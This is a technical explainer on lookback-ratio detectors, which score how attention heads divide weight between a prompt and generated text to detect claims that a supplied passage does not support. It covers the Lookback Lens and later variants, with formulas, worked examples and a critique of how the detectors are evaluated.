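# Lookback-ratio detectors for claims that a supplied passage does not support

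## Grounding, attention heads and detection scores

A lookback-ratio detector is a classifier that uses a language model's attention weights to estimate whether the document the model was given supports the text it is generating. The document may be an article that a user pastes in for a summary, or one of a few texts that a search system fetches for the model to answer from, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Even with the right document in its input, a model sometimes adds things the document does not contain.

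Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected 17,790 responses from six 2023 models for *RAGTruth* and had annotators mark every unsupported stretch of text. In one task, a model wrote an overview of a restaurant from a data record and customer reviews. One reviewer had written "Amazing happy hour and great people." The model's overview described a happy hour "available daily from 4 pm to 7 pm". The annotators marked the times because they appear nowhere in the material.

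The record and the reviews are the *passage*, the document or retrieved text that the model has to answer from or summarize. The *prompt* is everything the model receives before it starts writing, including the passage, the instructions and any question. The opening times are an *ungrounded claim*, a statement in the output that the passage does not support. Papers often call this a "contextual hallucination".

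### Grounded and true

The restaurant may well serve cheap drinks from four to seven, in which case the claim is true but still ungrounded. A claim can also be grounded but false. *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark of model-written summaries, illustrates its definition with a passage that includes the statement "water has a smell". A summary that repeats this statement is grounded, and one that corrects it to "water is odorless" is ungrounded. *FaithEval*, another benchmark, deliberately includes counterfactual passages to test whether models stay with the text they are given.

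Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, put the distinction into symbols. Let an answer contain claims $c$, let $R$ be the reference text, and let $R \models c$ mean that $R$ provides sufficient evidence for $c$. Under the first criterion, faithfulness, an answer is a hallucination if

$$\text{for some claim } c:\quad R \not\models c.$$

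Under the second, factual correctness, it is a hallucination if

$$\text{for some claim } c:\quad R \models \neg c \ \text{ or } \ (c \text{ is a specific factual claim and } c \text{ is untrue}).$$

The criteria disagree when a correct answer adds a true detail missing from $R$, because the answer fails the first criterion but passes the second. The reverse happens when an answer repeats a wrong date from $R$. Valjakka and colleagues had a model grade trivia answers by the first criterion and compared its grades with human labels for factual correctness. The model wrongly flagged 52.9% of the answers that the humans had accepted, but only 23.2% after the researchers cut the extra details out of the answers.

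Estimates of how often ungrounded claims are true vary with who judges them and which claims are counted. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, found that over 90% of the information that older summarizers added was wrong. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, looked only at added names, dates and numbers, and found 441 that were true and 421 that were not. One summary expanded the article's "Mr Juncker" to "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", which is correct and arguably helpful. In RAGTruth, the annotators thought 1,928 of 14,289 ungrounded spans (13.5%) might be true, including about 29% of those in question answering and 8% of those in news summaries.

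Researchers also disagree about whether adding a true detail that is missing from the source is an error. Maynez and colleagues accept such additions if they make the summary better and the summary is factually correct. Niu and colleagues count them as errors because models often get such details wrong and applications of this kind usually tell the model to keep to its sources. Lookback-ratio detectors also treat them as errors.

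### How a transformer writes

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers, which write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model processes the prompt and what it has already written, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one and appends it to the text.

The model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position, and a stack of layers updates these vectors in turn. Each layer has several *attention heads* working in parallel, which are the parts of the layer that move information between positions. Llama-2-7B-Chat, the Meta model on which the first lookback-ratio detector ran, has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads.

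To update the current position, a head first computes a score $s_i$ for each position $i$ available to it, by comparing a vector for the current position (the query) with a vector for position $i$ (the key). The softmax function turns these scores into *attention weights*:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Exponentials are positive and the denominator is their total, so the weights are positive and sum to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then multiplies another vector from each position (the value) by that position's weight and outputs the sum of the results.

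A group of tokens' *attention mass* is the sum of a head's attention weights over that group. The head's weights over all tokens sum to 1, so a head that places a mass of 0.7 on the prompt places 0.3 on everything else.

"Everything else" can only be output the model has already generated. During training, the model learns from finished texts that include later tokens, so the architecture masks those tokens. Otherwise, the model could learn to copy the next token instead of predicting it. Ogasa and Arase (2025), in *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, describe the resulting table of attention weights as lower triangular, meaning that the row for token $i$ has entries only for tokens 1 to $i$.

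*LEMON* (2026), a paper on monitoring models through their attention maps, notes that each output token comes from the query at the position before it. When the restaurant model generated the "4" in "from 4 pm", the relevant weights were those at "from". The first output token comes from the last position of the prompt, where all the attention mass is still on the prompt. After that, every head divides its mass between the prompt and the model's earlier output.

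### The idea under test

To reproduce a date from an article, a model presumably needs some heads to attend to the date in the text. The happy-hour times appear nowhere in the prompt, but the model can still attend to its own unfinished sentence, where "available daily from" should be followed by a time of day. A shift of attention from the prompt to the output might therefore be a sign that the model is inventing information.

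Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) turned this guess into a detector in *Lookback Lens*. For each attention head, they computed a lookback ratio, which compares the average weight on a prompt token with the average weight on a generated token. They then fed the ratios of all heads to a logistic regression. To get training labels, they had GPT-4o judge each response from the document alone. The paper calls the two classes "factual" and "hallucinated", but under those instructions a correct happy-hour time counts as hallucinated if the document doesn't include it.

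The guess that a model attends less to the passage when it makes an unsupported claim probably does not hold in every case. One passage in RAGTruth recommends 3D ultrasounds between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy and adds that the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. A model wrote that the best pictures come between weeks 20 and 32. It almost certainly attended to the passage to get those numbers, yet the passage does not support the claim. Lookback ratios are therefore at most probabilistic evidence, and a classifier has to learn how much weight to give them.

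### From many ratios to one probability

Logistic regression is about the simplest classifier that can do this. It multiplies each input $x_k$ by a learned coefficient $w_k$, adds the products and a constant $b$, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p = \sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training sets the coefficients to make the known labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large coefficients. In the Lookback Lens, $p$ is the probability that a stretch of text is grounded.

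A detector with only two heads might have coefficients of 4 and −2 and a constant of −1. Lookback ratios of 0.8 and 0.3 then give $z = 3.2 - 0.6 - 1 = 1.6$ and $p = 0.83$, so the text is probably grounded. Ratios of 0.4 and 0.5 give $z = -0.4$ and $p = 0.40$, so the probability of an ungrounded claim is 0.60. The second coefficient is negative because, for some heads, more attention to the prompt counts as evidence against grounding.

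### Scoring a detector

A lookback-ratio detector outputs a probability, so someone has to choose a threshold for flagging a claim as unsupported. Some quality measures depend on that threshold and others don't, and results can look very good or very poor depending on which kind a paper reports.

For example, an output might have 20 tokens, of which 2 are ungrounded. A detector gives each token a score, which is the estimated probability that the token is ungrounded. The 2 ungrounded tokens get 0.40 and 0.28. Among the 18 grounded tokens, one gets 0.45, two get 0.30 each and the other 15 get 0.02 each.

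AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen ungrounded token scores higher than a randomly chosen grounded one. It doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 2 ungrounded and 18 grounded tokens here form 2 × 18 = 36 pairs. The ungrounded token at 0.40 scores higher than 17 grounded tokens and the one at 0.28 scores higher than 15, so the AUROC is 32/36, or 0.89.

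*Precision* is the share of flagged tokens that really are ungrounded. *Recall* is the share of ungrounded tokens that the detector flags. F1 combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$ and stays low if either one is low. All three move with the threshold:

| Flag tokens scoring at least | Tokens flagged | Ungrounded among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 |
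| 0.35 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

The detector flags no tokens at the usual default threshold of 0.50. Its F1 is 0 (by convention, since the precision is undefined), but its AUROC is still 0.89. It labels 90% of the tokens correctly because 90% of them are grounded.

Low scores like these are normal for logistic regression on rare events. With an ordinary constant term, the fitted probabilities average to the share of ungrounded cases in the training data. If that share is 10%, a token reaches 0.5 only when its pattern of ratios is at least nine times as common among ungrounded tokens as among grounded ones. At 2%, the pattern has to be at least 49 times as common. A detector can rank tokens well even if no token reaches 0.5.

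Lowering the threshold makes the detector flag more tokens, but F1 can still be low when ungrounded tokens are rare. Suppose a detector catches 80% of ungrounded tokens and wrongly flags 10% of grounded ones. On 1,000 tokens, half of them ungrounded, it would make 400 correct flags and 50 false ones, for an F1 of 0.84. If only 20 of the 1,000 tokens were ungrounded, it would make 16 correct flags and 98 false ones. Precision would fall to 0.14 and F1 to 0.24, although the detector separates the two kinds of token equally well in both cases.

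Real data can be about that imbalanced, especially at the level of single tokens. In the question-answering part of RAGTruth, 378 of the 989 answers by the model Mistral-7B contain at least one ungrounded span. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, used a test set drawn from the same kind of answers, in which only 673 of 11,914 tokens lay inside such spans. They tried to detect the first token of each span, which is rarer still, using a model's hidden states (the vectors themselves) where lookback detectors use attention weights. On answers by a different, smaller model, where 2.4% of tokens were first tokens, one of their classifiers had an AUROC of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.33. On the Mistral answers, another had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.02, so it must have correctly flagged one of the 57 first tokens and missed the other 56, with no false alarms.

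For rare targets, many researchers therefore add the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision across all levels of recall. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends it for this reason. A random detector would score the share of positive cases rather than 0.5, so Gupta and Buscaldi's 0.36 on the 2.4% task is about fifteen times the chance level. Like F1, this area depends on whether grounded or ungrounded text counts as the positive class, while AUROC does not.

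When Ogasa and Arase trained the Lookback Lens on RAGTruth and scored it token by token, its F1 on summaries was zero because it classified everything as grounded. An F1 of zero could mean that the ratios carry no information, or that the threshold was above every score. *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (2025) evaluated the detector on other data without a threshold and reported an AUROC of about 0.71 for question answering and 0.72 for news summaries. The areas under the precision-recall curve were 0.31 and 0.17, respectively.

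## How the lookback ratio is calculated

Chuang and colleagues calculate a separate lookback ratio for every attention head at every step.

### The formula

Suppose the prompt has $N$ tokens and the model is about to produce its $t$-th output token, so $t-1$ output tokens already exist. A head has one attention weight $\alpha_i$ for each position $i$. Positions 1 to $N$ are the prompt, and positions $N+1$ to $N+t-1$ are the output so far. The calculation starts with the mean weight on a prompt token:

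$$A_t(\text{prompt}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i.$$

Next comes the mean weight on a generated token:

$$A_t(\text{new}) = \frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{j=N+1}^{N+t-1}\alpha_j.$$

The lookback ratio is the first mean divided by the sum of the two:

$$LR_t = \frac{A_t(\text{prompt})}{A_t(\text{prompt}) + A_t(\text{new})}.$$

For example, a head might put weights of 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 on a four-token prompt and 0.1 and 0.3 on two output tokens. The means are 0.15 and 0.20, so the ratio is 0.15/(0.15 + 0.20), or about 0.43. The ratio would be 0.5 if prompt tokens and output tokens had the same mean weight.

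The second group includes the latest output token, which is also the position the head's query comes from. Any attention weight on that token therefore lowers the ratio.

With Llama-2-7B-Chat, each step gives 1,024 ratios, one per head. To score a span of several tokens, Chuang and colleagues average each head's ratios over the span, so the logistic regression gets 1,024 inputs whatever the span's length.

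### Mean weight and attention mass

The lookback ratio differs from the share of attention that goes to the prompt. In the small example, the prompt gets 60% of the attention, but the ratio is 0.43. The gap is much larger with realistic lengths.

Let $m$ be the attention mass on the prompt. The head's weights sum to 1, so the mass on the output is $1-m$, and the two means are $m/N$ and $(1-m)/(t-1)$. Putting these into the formula gives

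$$LR_t = \frac{m/N}{m/N + (1-m)/(t-1)},$$

and multiplying the top and bottom by $N(t-1)$ gives

$$LR_t = \frac{m(t-1)}{m(t-1) + (1-m)N}.$$

If a head gives 60% of its attention to a 900-token prompt ($m = 0.6$), its lookback ratio is 6/(6 + 360), or about 0.016, after 10 generated tokens. After 100, with the same 60% on the prompt, it is 60/(60 + 360), or about 0.143. The ratio rises because the other 40% is spread over more output tokens, averaging 0.04 per token in the first case and 0.004 in the second.

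If a head instead puts the same weight on every token, the two means are equal and the ratio is always 0.5. The prompt's mass is then $N/(N+t-1)$, which falls as the output grows. The table compares a uniform head with two heads whose prompt mass stays fixed, again for a prompt of 900 tokens.

| Output tokens so far | Uniform head: prompt mass | Uniform head: ratio | Ratio if prompt mass stays at 0.6 | Ratio if prompt mass stays at 0.9 |
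|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.989 | 0.500 | 0.016 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.143 | 0.500 |
| 250 | 0.783 | 0.500 | 0.294 | 0.714 |

Dividing by the number of tokens is a sensible correction for a head that spreads its attention widely. Without it, the head's lookback ratio would fall as the output grew, because there would be more output to attend to. But some heads might always put, for example, 0.4 of their weight on the last two tokens and the rest on the prompt. For such a head, the correction makes the ratio rise as the output grows, because the formula averages the same 0.4 over more output tokens.

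The effect of length is easier to see in odds:

$$\frac{LR_t}{1-LR_t} = \frac{m}{1-m}\cdot\frac{t-1}{N}.$$

The last factor is the same for every head at a given step, so ranking the heads by ratio gives the same order as ranking them by prompt mass. The order can differ across steps. A head with a prompt mass of 0.6 after 100 tokens has a ratio of 0.143, while one with a mass of 0.4 after 250 tokens has a higher ratio, 0.156. A longer prompt also lowers the ratio. Doubling the prompt to 1,800 tokens reduces the first head's ratio to 0.077 if its prompt mass stays the same.

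The Lookback Lens applies the same coefficients at every step and to every prompt, although its inputs partly depend on the length of the prompt and of the response so far. Chuang and colleagues allowed responses of up to 256 tokens, long enough for these inputs to drift substantially.

### The first token

The lookback ratio is undefined at the first output token because there are no generated tokens to average over, so $A_1(\text{new})$ is 0/0. *LEMON*, which uses lookback ratios as a baseline, sets this mean to 0. Every head then has a ratio of exactly 1, so the classifier gets no information about grounding from the first token.

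The convention can also distort averages that include later tokens. For the head with a fixed prompt mass of 0.6 and a prompt of 900 tokens, the ratios for output tokens 2 to 8 are all below 0.012. The average over the first eight tokens is still about 0.13, because the first token's ratio is 1. The average over tokens 2 to 9 is about 0.007. Moving the window by one token changes the input by a factor of almost 18, although the head's attention pattern is the same. Leaving out the first token would avoid the jump.

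### Prompt or passage

Chuang and colleagues call the first group of tokens the "context", but it covers the whole prompt, including the instructions and the question as well as the passage. In their question-answering data, it also includes two irrelevant documents, one on each side of the document with the answer. Attention to any of these raises the ratio as much as attention to the document with the answer does. So does attention to an attention sink, a token (often the first) that receives a lot of attention regardless of its meaning.

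Suppose 700 of the 900 prompt tokens are the passage and the other 200 are instructions and the question. After 100 output tokens, one head puts 0.5 of its attention on the passage, 0.1 on the rest of the prompt and 0.4 on the output. Another head puts 0.1 on the passage, 0.5 on the rest of the prompt and 0.4 on the output. Both have a lookback ratio of 0.143 because the first mean covers the whole prompt. If it covered only the passage, the ratios would be 0.152 and 0.034.

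*A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) uses the Lookback Lens as a baseline and restricts the first mean to the source text. It takes the attention weights from a separate model that reads the finished text. Chuang and colleagues preferred weights from the model that wrote the text because they considered them more meaningful.

Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), in *AggTruth*, dropped the comparison with the output. They argue that counting the system prompt and the question could make the Lookback Lens less robust when the input changes. Their detector uses only the weights $a_1, \dots, a_C$ on the $C$ passage tokens, and they tried four ways of turning these weights into one number per head. It did better than the Lookback Lens in several of their tests.

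The simplest is the sum,

$$\text{Sum} = \sum_{i=1}^{C} a_i,$$

which is the attention mass on the passage. A low sum can mean that the head is attending to the output, but it can also mean that the head is attending to the question. The number alone doesn't distinguish the two.

The sum also tends to fall as the response gets longer, because the head has more tokens to divide its attention among. Matys and colleagues therefore give the classifier one more input, the length of the passage as a share of all the tokens so far, or $C/(N+t-1)$. A uniform head would have exactly this sum. With a passage of 700 tokens in a prompt of 900, this share is 0.77 after 10 output tokens and 0.70 after 100. The lookback ratio corrects for length by division, separately for each head. A logistic regression can only add or subtract a multiple of the passage share, so its correction is cruder, but training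 sets the size of that multiple.

The second feature compares heads with each other. For head $h$ in a layer of $H$ heads, with passage weights $\mathbf{a}_h$, it is the average cosine similarity to the other heads in that layer:

$$\text{CosSim}_h = \frac{1}{H-1}\sum_{h' \neq h}\frac{\mathbf{a}_h\cdot\mathbf{a}_{h'}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}_h\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{a}_{h'}\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if two heads spread their attention over the passage in the same proportions and 0 if they attend to entirely different tokens. Matys and colleagues suspected that heads become more alike when a model produces unreliable content, because the model then has no clear focus.

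The other two features treat the weights as a probability distribution. The passage weights usually sum to less than 1, so the researchers append the missing amount as an extra entry. Rescaling the weights instead would have erased the information about how much attention the passage gets. One of the features is the entropy,

$$\text{Entropy} = -\sum_i a_i\log_2 a_i,$$

which is low if the head concentrates on a few tokens and high if it spreads its attention. Consider two heads that each put a mass of 0.5 on a 700-token passage. If one puts it all on a single token, its entropy is 1 bit, counting the extra entry. If the other spreads it evenly, its entropy is about 5.7 bits. Their sums are identical, and their lookback ratios would be too if they put the same mass on the rest of the prompt.

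The last feature, the Jensen-Shannon distance, measures how far a head's distribution $\mathbf{a}$ is from the average distribution $\mathbf{r}$ of its layer. With $\mathbf{q} = (\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{r})/2$, it is

$$\text{JS-Div} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\sum_i\left(a_i\ln\frac{a_i}{q_i} + r_i\ln\frac{r_i}{q_i}\right)}.$$

It is 0 for a head that matches the average. Matys and colleagues thought of hallucinations as outliers and expected the stability of these distributions across layers to help detect them.

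### One ratio per chunk

In retrieval-augmented generation, the passage often consists of several chunks, and a single ratio cannot show which of them a head attends to. Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, calculate a separate ratio for each chunk $c_i$:

$$LR_t(c_i) = \frac{K\,A_t(c_i)}{A_t(\text{context}) + A_t(\text{output})}.$$

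Here $A_t(c_i)$ is the mean weight on a token of the chunk and $K$ is the maximum number of chunks, which was 10 in the experiments. The researchers left the opening instructions and the user's question out of the ratios because they thought these should not matter for judging factuality. They averaged each ratio over the whole answer and used zeros for missing chunks. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 1,024 heads, this gives 10,240 inputs.

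The paper gives the range of these ratios as 0 to 1, but the formula gives $K/2$, or 5, under uniform attention. The error is probably harmless because the researchers linearly rescale each answer's ratios to run from 0 to 1 before classification, which cancels a constant factor such as $K$. More importantly, the rescaling also removes the overall level of attention to the retrieved text. Halving every ratio in an answer would not change the classifier's inputs, so it has to rely on the pattern across heads and chunks.

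Geissler and colleagues compared this version with ratios for the full prompt. They took questions from Natural Questions and the 12 datasets of RAGBench, sorted the datasets into four groups of about 6,500 examples, and used GPT-3.5 to judge the answers. The two versions performed similarly in training. On test data from the same group as the training data, the best AUROC was 0.77 with chunk ratios and 0.82 with full-prompt ratios. The full-prompt detectors were up to 12% better, especially when the test data came from a different group.

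Attention to the instructions and the question seems to account for most of the difference. Having 10,240 inputs for only a few thousand examples may also contribute, but the test AUROC never exceeded 0.77 when the researchers averaged over the chunks, which leaves one input per head and still excludes the instructions and the question.

Geissler and colleagues see this as a reason to distrust the full-prompt ratios. A detector might learn, for example, that answers to finance questions are more often wrong, without learning to tell whether the passage supports a particular answer. They recommend chunk ratios despite the lower scores.

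The finance example is a conjecture, and the results fit it only partly. A shortcut based on subject matter should help most on data that resembles the training data, but the full-prompt ratios had their largest advantage on other groups. However, two of the four groups contain finance questions, so the shortcut could carry over between them. Attention to the question may also be real evidence that a claim is unsupported. If a model can't get an answer from the retrieved text, it may rely on the wording of the question instead, and a detector that ignores the question would miss this.

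### One ratio per segment

Mi, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Consistency as a Bridge*, divide the input by function. Their four segments are the opening instruction, the question, the short cue that tells the model to start answering ("A:"), and the output so far. They average a head's weights within each segment and divide each mean by the sum of all four:

$$r_s = \frac{A_s}{\sum_{s'}A_{s'}}.$$

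With two segments, prompt and output, $r_{\text{prompt}}$ is the ordinary lookback ratio. With four, a head that attends uniformly has a ratio of 0.25 for each segment. The researchers also ask the model to judge its own answer, and they use six segments for this second prompt.

Because the formula uses means, very short segments can have large values. A two-token cue with a mass of 0.02 has a mean of 0.01 per token, and a 20-token question needs a mass of 0.2 to match it.

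Mi and colleagues use prompts that contain no passage, so the model answers trivia and exam questions from memory. The labels record whether the answers are true. The ratios from these prompts may still help detect false answers, but they cannot measure whether a supplied text supports an answer.

### Which weights belong to which token

Chuang and colleagues describe each output token by the attention weights of the step that produced it. Matys and colleagues object that the model computes these weights before it chooses the token. In the happy-hour example, if the model had picked "5" instead of "4" after "from", every lookback ratio for that token would have been unchanged.

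Chuang and colleagues also use their detector to steer the model while it writes. They acknowledge that all candidate tokens within a step share the same attention pattern, so they have the detector compare candidate continuations of several tokens instead of single tokens.

Matys and colleagues propose describing token $t$ by the attention weights from step $t+1$, when the token is part of the input and the query at its position determines the weights. They hypothesize that otherwise the features assigned to each token belong to the token before it.

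Both choices have advantages. The weights at "from" helped determine which time the model chose. But models often pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a head could attend to the correct time in the passage, and the model could give that time a high probability, yet still output a different one. The weights at "from" would then be the same as for a correct answer, and only the later weights could differ.

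The choice of alignment makes little difference to an average over eight tokens, because shifting by one step replaces only one of the eight sets of ratios. It matters more for detectors that score single tokens, because the original alignment takes the ratios for the first token of an ungrounded span from the position just before the span, which may be grounded.

The later alignment also avoids the undefined ratio, because the first output token gets its ratios from step 2, when one generated token exists. However, the detector can score a token only one step after the model has written it.

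### Other quantities with the same name

Some papers define the lookback ratio differently, so their numbers are not directly comparable. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, put the mean weight on the response in the numerator. This reverses the scale, so higher values mean more attention to the response. If the definitions are otherwise the same, a ratio of 0.143 would become 0.857.

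Their definition also divides the response weights by the number of tokens in the response, whereas the original divides by the number generated so far. If this means the length of the finished response, the ratio for a head with a fixed prompt mass no longer drifts as the output grows. But a uniform head starts near 0 on their scale and reaches 0.5 only at the last token. A detector that runs while the model is writing could not use this version, because the final length would not be available yet.

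Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What are Models Thinking about?*, define the lookback ratio as the proportion of a token's attention that goes to all earlier tokens, whether they are in the prompt or the output. In a model that cannot attend to later tokens, this ratio is 1 minus the weight that the token puts on itself. A head that attends only to the passage therefore scores 1, as does a head that attends only to earlier output. Wang and colleagues found that their ratio separated hallucinated from factual outputs for news summaries but not on HaluEval, a benchmark they used for factual errors. Neither result tests the ratio used in the Lookback Lens.

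*LookBack* (2026) covers models that answer questions about images. Its "visual lookback score" reduces the attention mass on the image tokens to one number per generated token, rather than one per head. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) is about a different subject. It uses "lookback" for a mechanism in which a model stores a reference to a piece of information at two places in the text, then later uses attention to match the two copies and retrieve the information.

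## Training the detector and its first results

Chuang and colleagues trained and tested the Lookback Lens in 2024 on text from Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small 2023 model that Meta has since replaced with newer ones. Other researchers reused parts of the procedure, including the eight-token window and the training code, so its weaknesses matter beyond this one model.

### Collecting labeled text

The detector learns from examples of grounded and ungrounded text. Chuang and colleagues generated these by having Llama-2-7B-Chat summarize 1,000 news articles from CNN/DM, a collection of CNN and Daily Mail stories, and answer 2,655 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches with answers in Wikipedia. They supplied only three documents with each question because they wanted to study ungrounded claims, not the separate problem of finding a fact in a very long prompt. The model chose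 the most probable token at each step, which is called greedy decoding.

GPT-4o then compared each response with its document. It also received a reference summary or a list of accepted answers. It had to explain its reasoning, give a verdict of true or false and, if the verdict was false, list the "exact phrases or name entities" at fault. It judged 49.6% of the summaries and 67.8% of the answers true, leaving 504 summaries and about 855 answers with at least one problem. The labeling cost about $28.

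Anyone who repeats this step should check the instructions that Chuang and colleagues published with their code, where the command for labeling the CNN/DM summaries points to a file of articles from XSum, a different news collection. This is probably a typo, because GPT-4o would have rejected nearly every summary if it had compared them with unrelated articles.

The researchers considered but did not use HaluEval, an existing dataset in which GPT-3.5 deliberately wrote the hallucinated responses and the correct ones came from elsewhere. A classifier trained on such data might learn to recognize GPT-3.5's writing, and would then score well on HaluEval without being able to detect ungrounded claims. When one model writes all the responses under the same instructions, the classifier can't use authorship to predict the label.

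### Checking the labels

Chuang and colleagues had people check GPT-4o's verdicts on 70 summaries. Each evaluator saw the article, the reference summary, the model's summary and GPT-4o's judgment, and decided whether GPT-4o was right. The researchers and their colleagues agreed with it in 68 cases. Two paid crowdworkers then checked each summary. Evaluators disagreed with GPT-4o in 9 of the 210 individual judgments, and a majority disagreed in 2 of the 70 cases. For question answering, three crowdworkers checked each of 50 answers, and a majority agreed with GPT-4o on 47.

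The 97% and 94% rates are high, but people who see a verdict and its explanation first may tend to accept it. Matys and colleagues compared GPT-4o with one human expert on 75 of their own samples and reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.7, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If both judges reject half the samples, a kappa of 0.7 means they agree on 85% of them.

The 70 summaries also came from XSum, although the detector's training summaries came from CNN/DM. XSum summaries are typically a single sentence, so a judge is less likely to overlook something.

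Chuang and colleagues also report no separate check of where the marked spans begin and end. The evaluators only gave a yes-or-no answer about GPT-4o's judgment. The detector learns from those boundaries, which are often debatable. In the ultrasound example from RAGTruth, one judge might mark only the two week numbers and another the whole clause. Both would call the answer false, but they would give the detector different training examples.

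### Predefined spans and windows

Chuang and colleagues turned the marked responses into training examples in two ways. In the *predefined span* setting, each phrase that GPT-4o marked is an ungrounded example. Each response that GPT-4o accepted is a grounded example. In the other responses, the text before the first marked phrase and the text after the last one are also grounded examples. Every example is therefore entirely grounded or entirely ungrounded, according to GPT-4o's labels.

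In real use, a detector has no marked phrases. In the *sliding window* setting, it scores every run of eight consecutive tokens, moving along one token at a time. A window counts as ungrounded if it contains any token from a marked phrase.

For example, a 100-token summary might contain one ungrounded five-token phrase at positions 80 to 84. The predefined span setting produces three examples: the first 79 tokens, the phrase and the last 16 tokens. The sliding window setting produces 93 examples, of which 12 count as ungrounded. Only 4 of those contain the whole phrase, and all 12 contain at least three grounded tokens.

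Grounded tokens in a window dilute the signal from an ungrounded phrase. Suppose one head has a lookback ratio of 0.30 on grounded tokens and 0.20 on ungrounded ones. The marked five-token phrase then averages 0.20, which is easy to tell from 0.30. An eight-token window that contains only one token of the phrase averages 0.2875, but it has the same label as a window that contains all five.

In both settings, the researchers used the 1,024 averaged ratios as inputs to scikit-learn's logistic regression. They kept the library's default settings, including its penalty on large coefficients, except that they raised the limit on training steps to 1,000 so that the fit would converge.

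The default settings give every example the same weight, even when ungrounded text is rare. This may explain why the detector flagged almost nothing when Ogasa and Arase retrained it with the published code. Matys and colleagues gave the rarer class more weight in their experiments.

### The scores

Chuang and colleagues measured performance on the training task with two-fold validation. They split the examples in half, trained on one half and tested on the other, then swapped the halves and averaged the scores. They also tested each detector on the task it wasn't trained on, using the detector trained on answers to score summaries and vice versa.

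They compared the Lookback Lens with two other kinds of detector. The first was a logistic regression on the model's hidden states, the vectors that each layer passes to the next. A single layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat gives 4,096 numbers per token, four times the number of lookback ratios. The second was an entailment classifier, a separate model that estimates whether one text supports another. For this, they fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-base, a small language model, on the same labels.

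| Detector | Trained on | Spans, same task | Spans, other task | Windows, same task | Windows, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | Answers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Lookback Lens | Summaries | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Hidden states, layer 28 | Answers | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| Hidden states, layer 28 | Summaries | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| Entailment classifier | Answers | – | 0.55 | – | 0.53 |
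| Entailment classifier | Summaries | – | 0.71 | – | 0.65 |

All values are AUROCs. Layers 24 and 32 gave similar results to layer 28. The published window scores for layer 24 are identical for both directions of training, which may be a copying error.

On predefined spans, the Lookback Lens and the hidden-state detector perform about equally well. The Lookback Lens is clearly better within summarization, but the detector using hidden states from layer 28 is slightly better when detectors trained on summaries are applied to answers. Chuang and colleagues fairly describe their detector as slightly better overall. It is still notable that the Lookback Lens performs about as well as a detector using the model's internal representation of the text, because lookback ratios measure only how each head divides its attention and contain no direct information about what the text means.

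The hidden-state classifiers reached an AUROC of 1.00 on their training spans, and the Lookback Lens reached 0.98. A linear classifier with 4,096 inputs, trained on a few thousand examples or fewer, can often separate the classes by fitting chance patterns in the training data. The Lookback Lens has fewer inputs, which partly protects it from this overfitting.

With windows, the hidden-state detector scores far higher than the Lookback Lens on the training task, but it falls to between 0.56 and 0.59 on the other task, where the Lookback Lens scores 0.66. The researchers tried to improve the hidden-state detector by combining four layers into 16,384 inputs, by pooling all 32 layers and by using the outputs of the attention blocks instead. None of these versions scored above 0.61 on the other task.

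An AUROC of 0.66 is well above chance but too weak for flagging individual phrases without many false alarms.

The entailment classifiers do worse in most comparisons. Chuang and colleagues also tested a ready-made one from Vectara, trained on roughly 731,000 examples. Its AUROC on predefined spans was 0.77 for summaries but only 0.59 for answers. On windows, it reached 0.57 for summaries and 0.62 for answers. The test is difficult for these classifiers because they normally judge complete statements, and eight tokens cut from the middle of a sentence may not state anything that a document could support or contradict. Even so, the fine-tuned entailment classifier came within about 0.01 of the Lookback Lens on windows from answers.

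Chuang and colleagues ran each experiment once. In the sample output they published with their code, the AUROC for summary spans on the training task is 0.87, compared with 0.89 in the paper. The other seven Lookback Lens scores differ from the paper's by less than 0.01. Differences of one or two hundredths between detectors therefore mean little.

The researchers also used the window detector to choose among eight sampled continuations at a time as the model wrote. This raised the share of XSum summaries that GPT-4o accepted from 49.0% to 58.6%.

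### Shortcuts in the predefined spans

The two classes of predefined spans differ in more than grounding. The ungrounded examples are phrases that GPT-4o picked out, often just a name or a number, while the grounded examples can be whole paragraphs. A classifier could score well by learning to recognize either type of span, without detecting whether the passage supports it.

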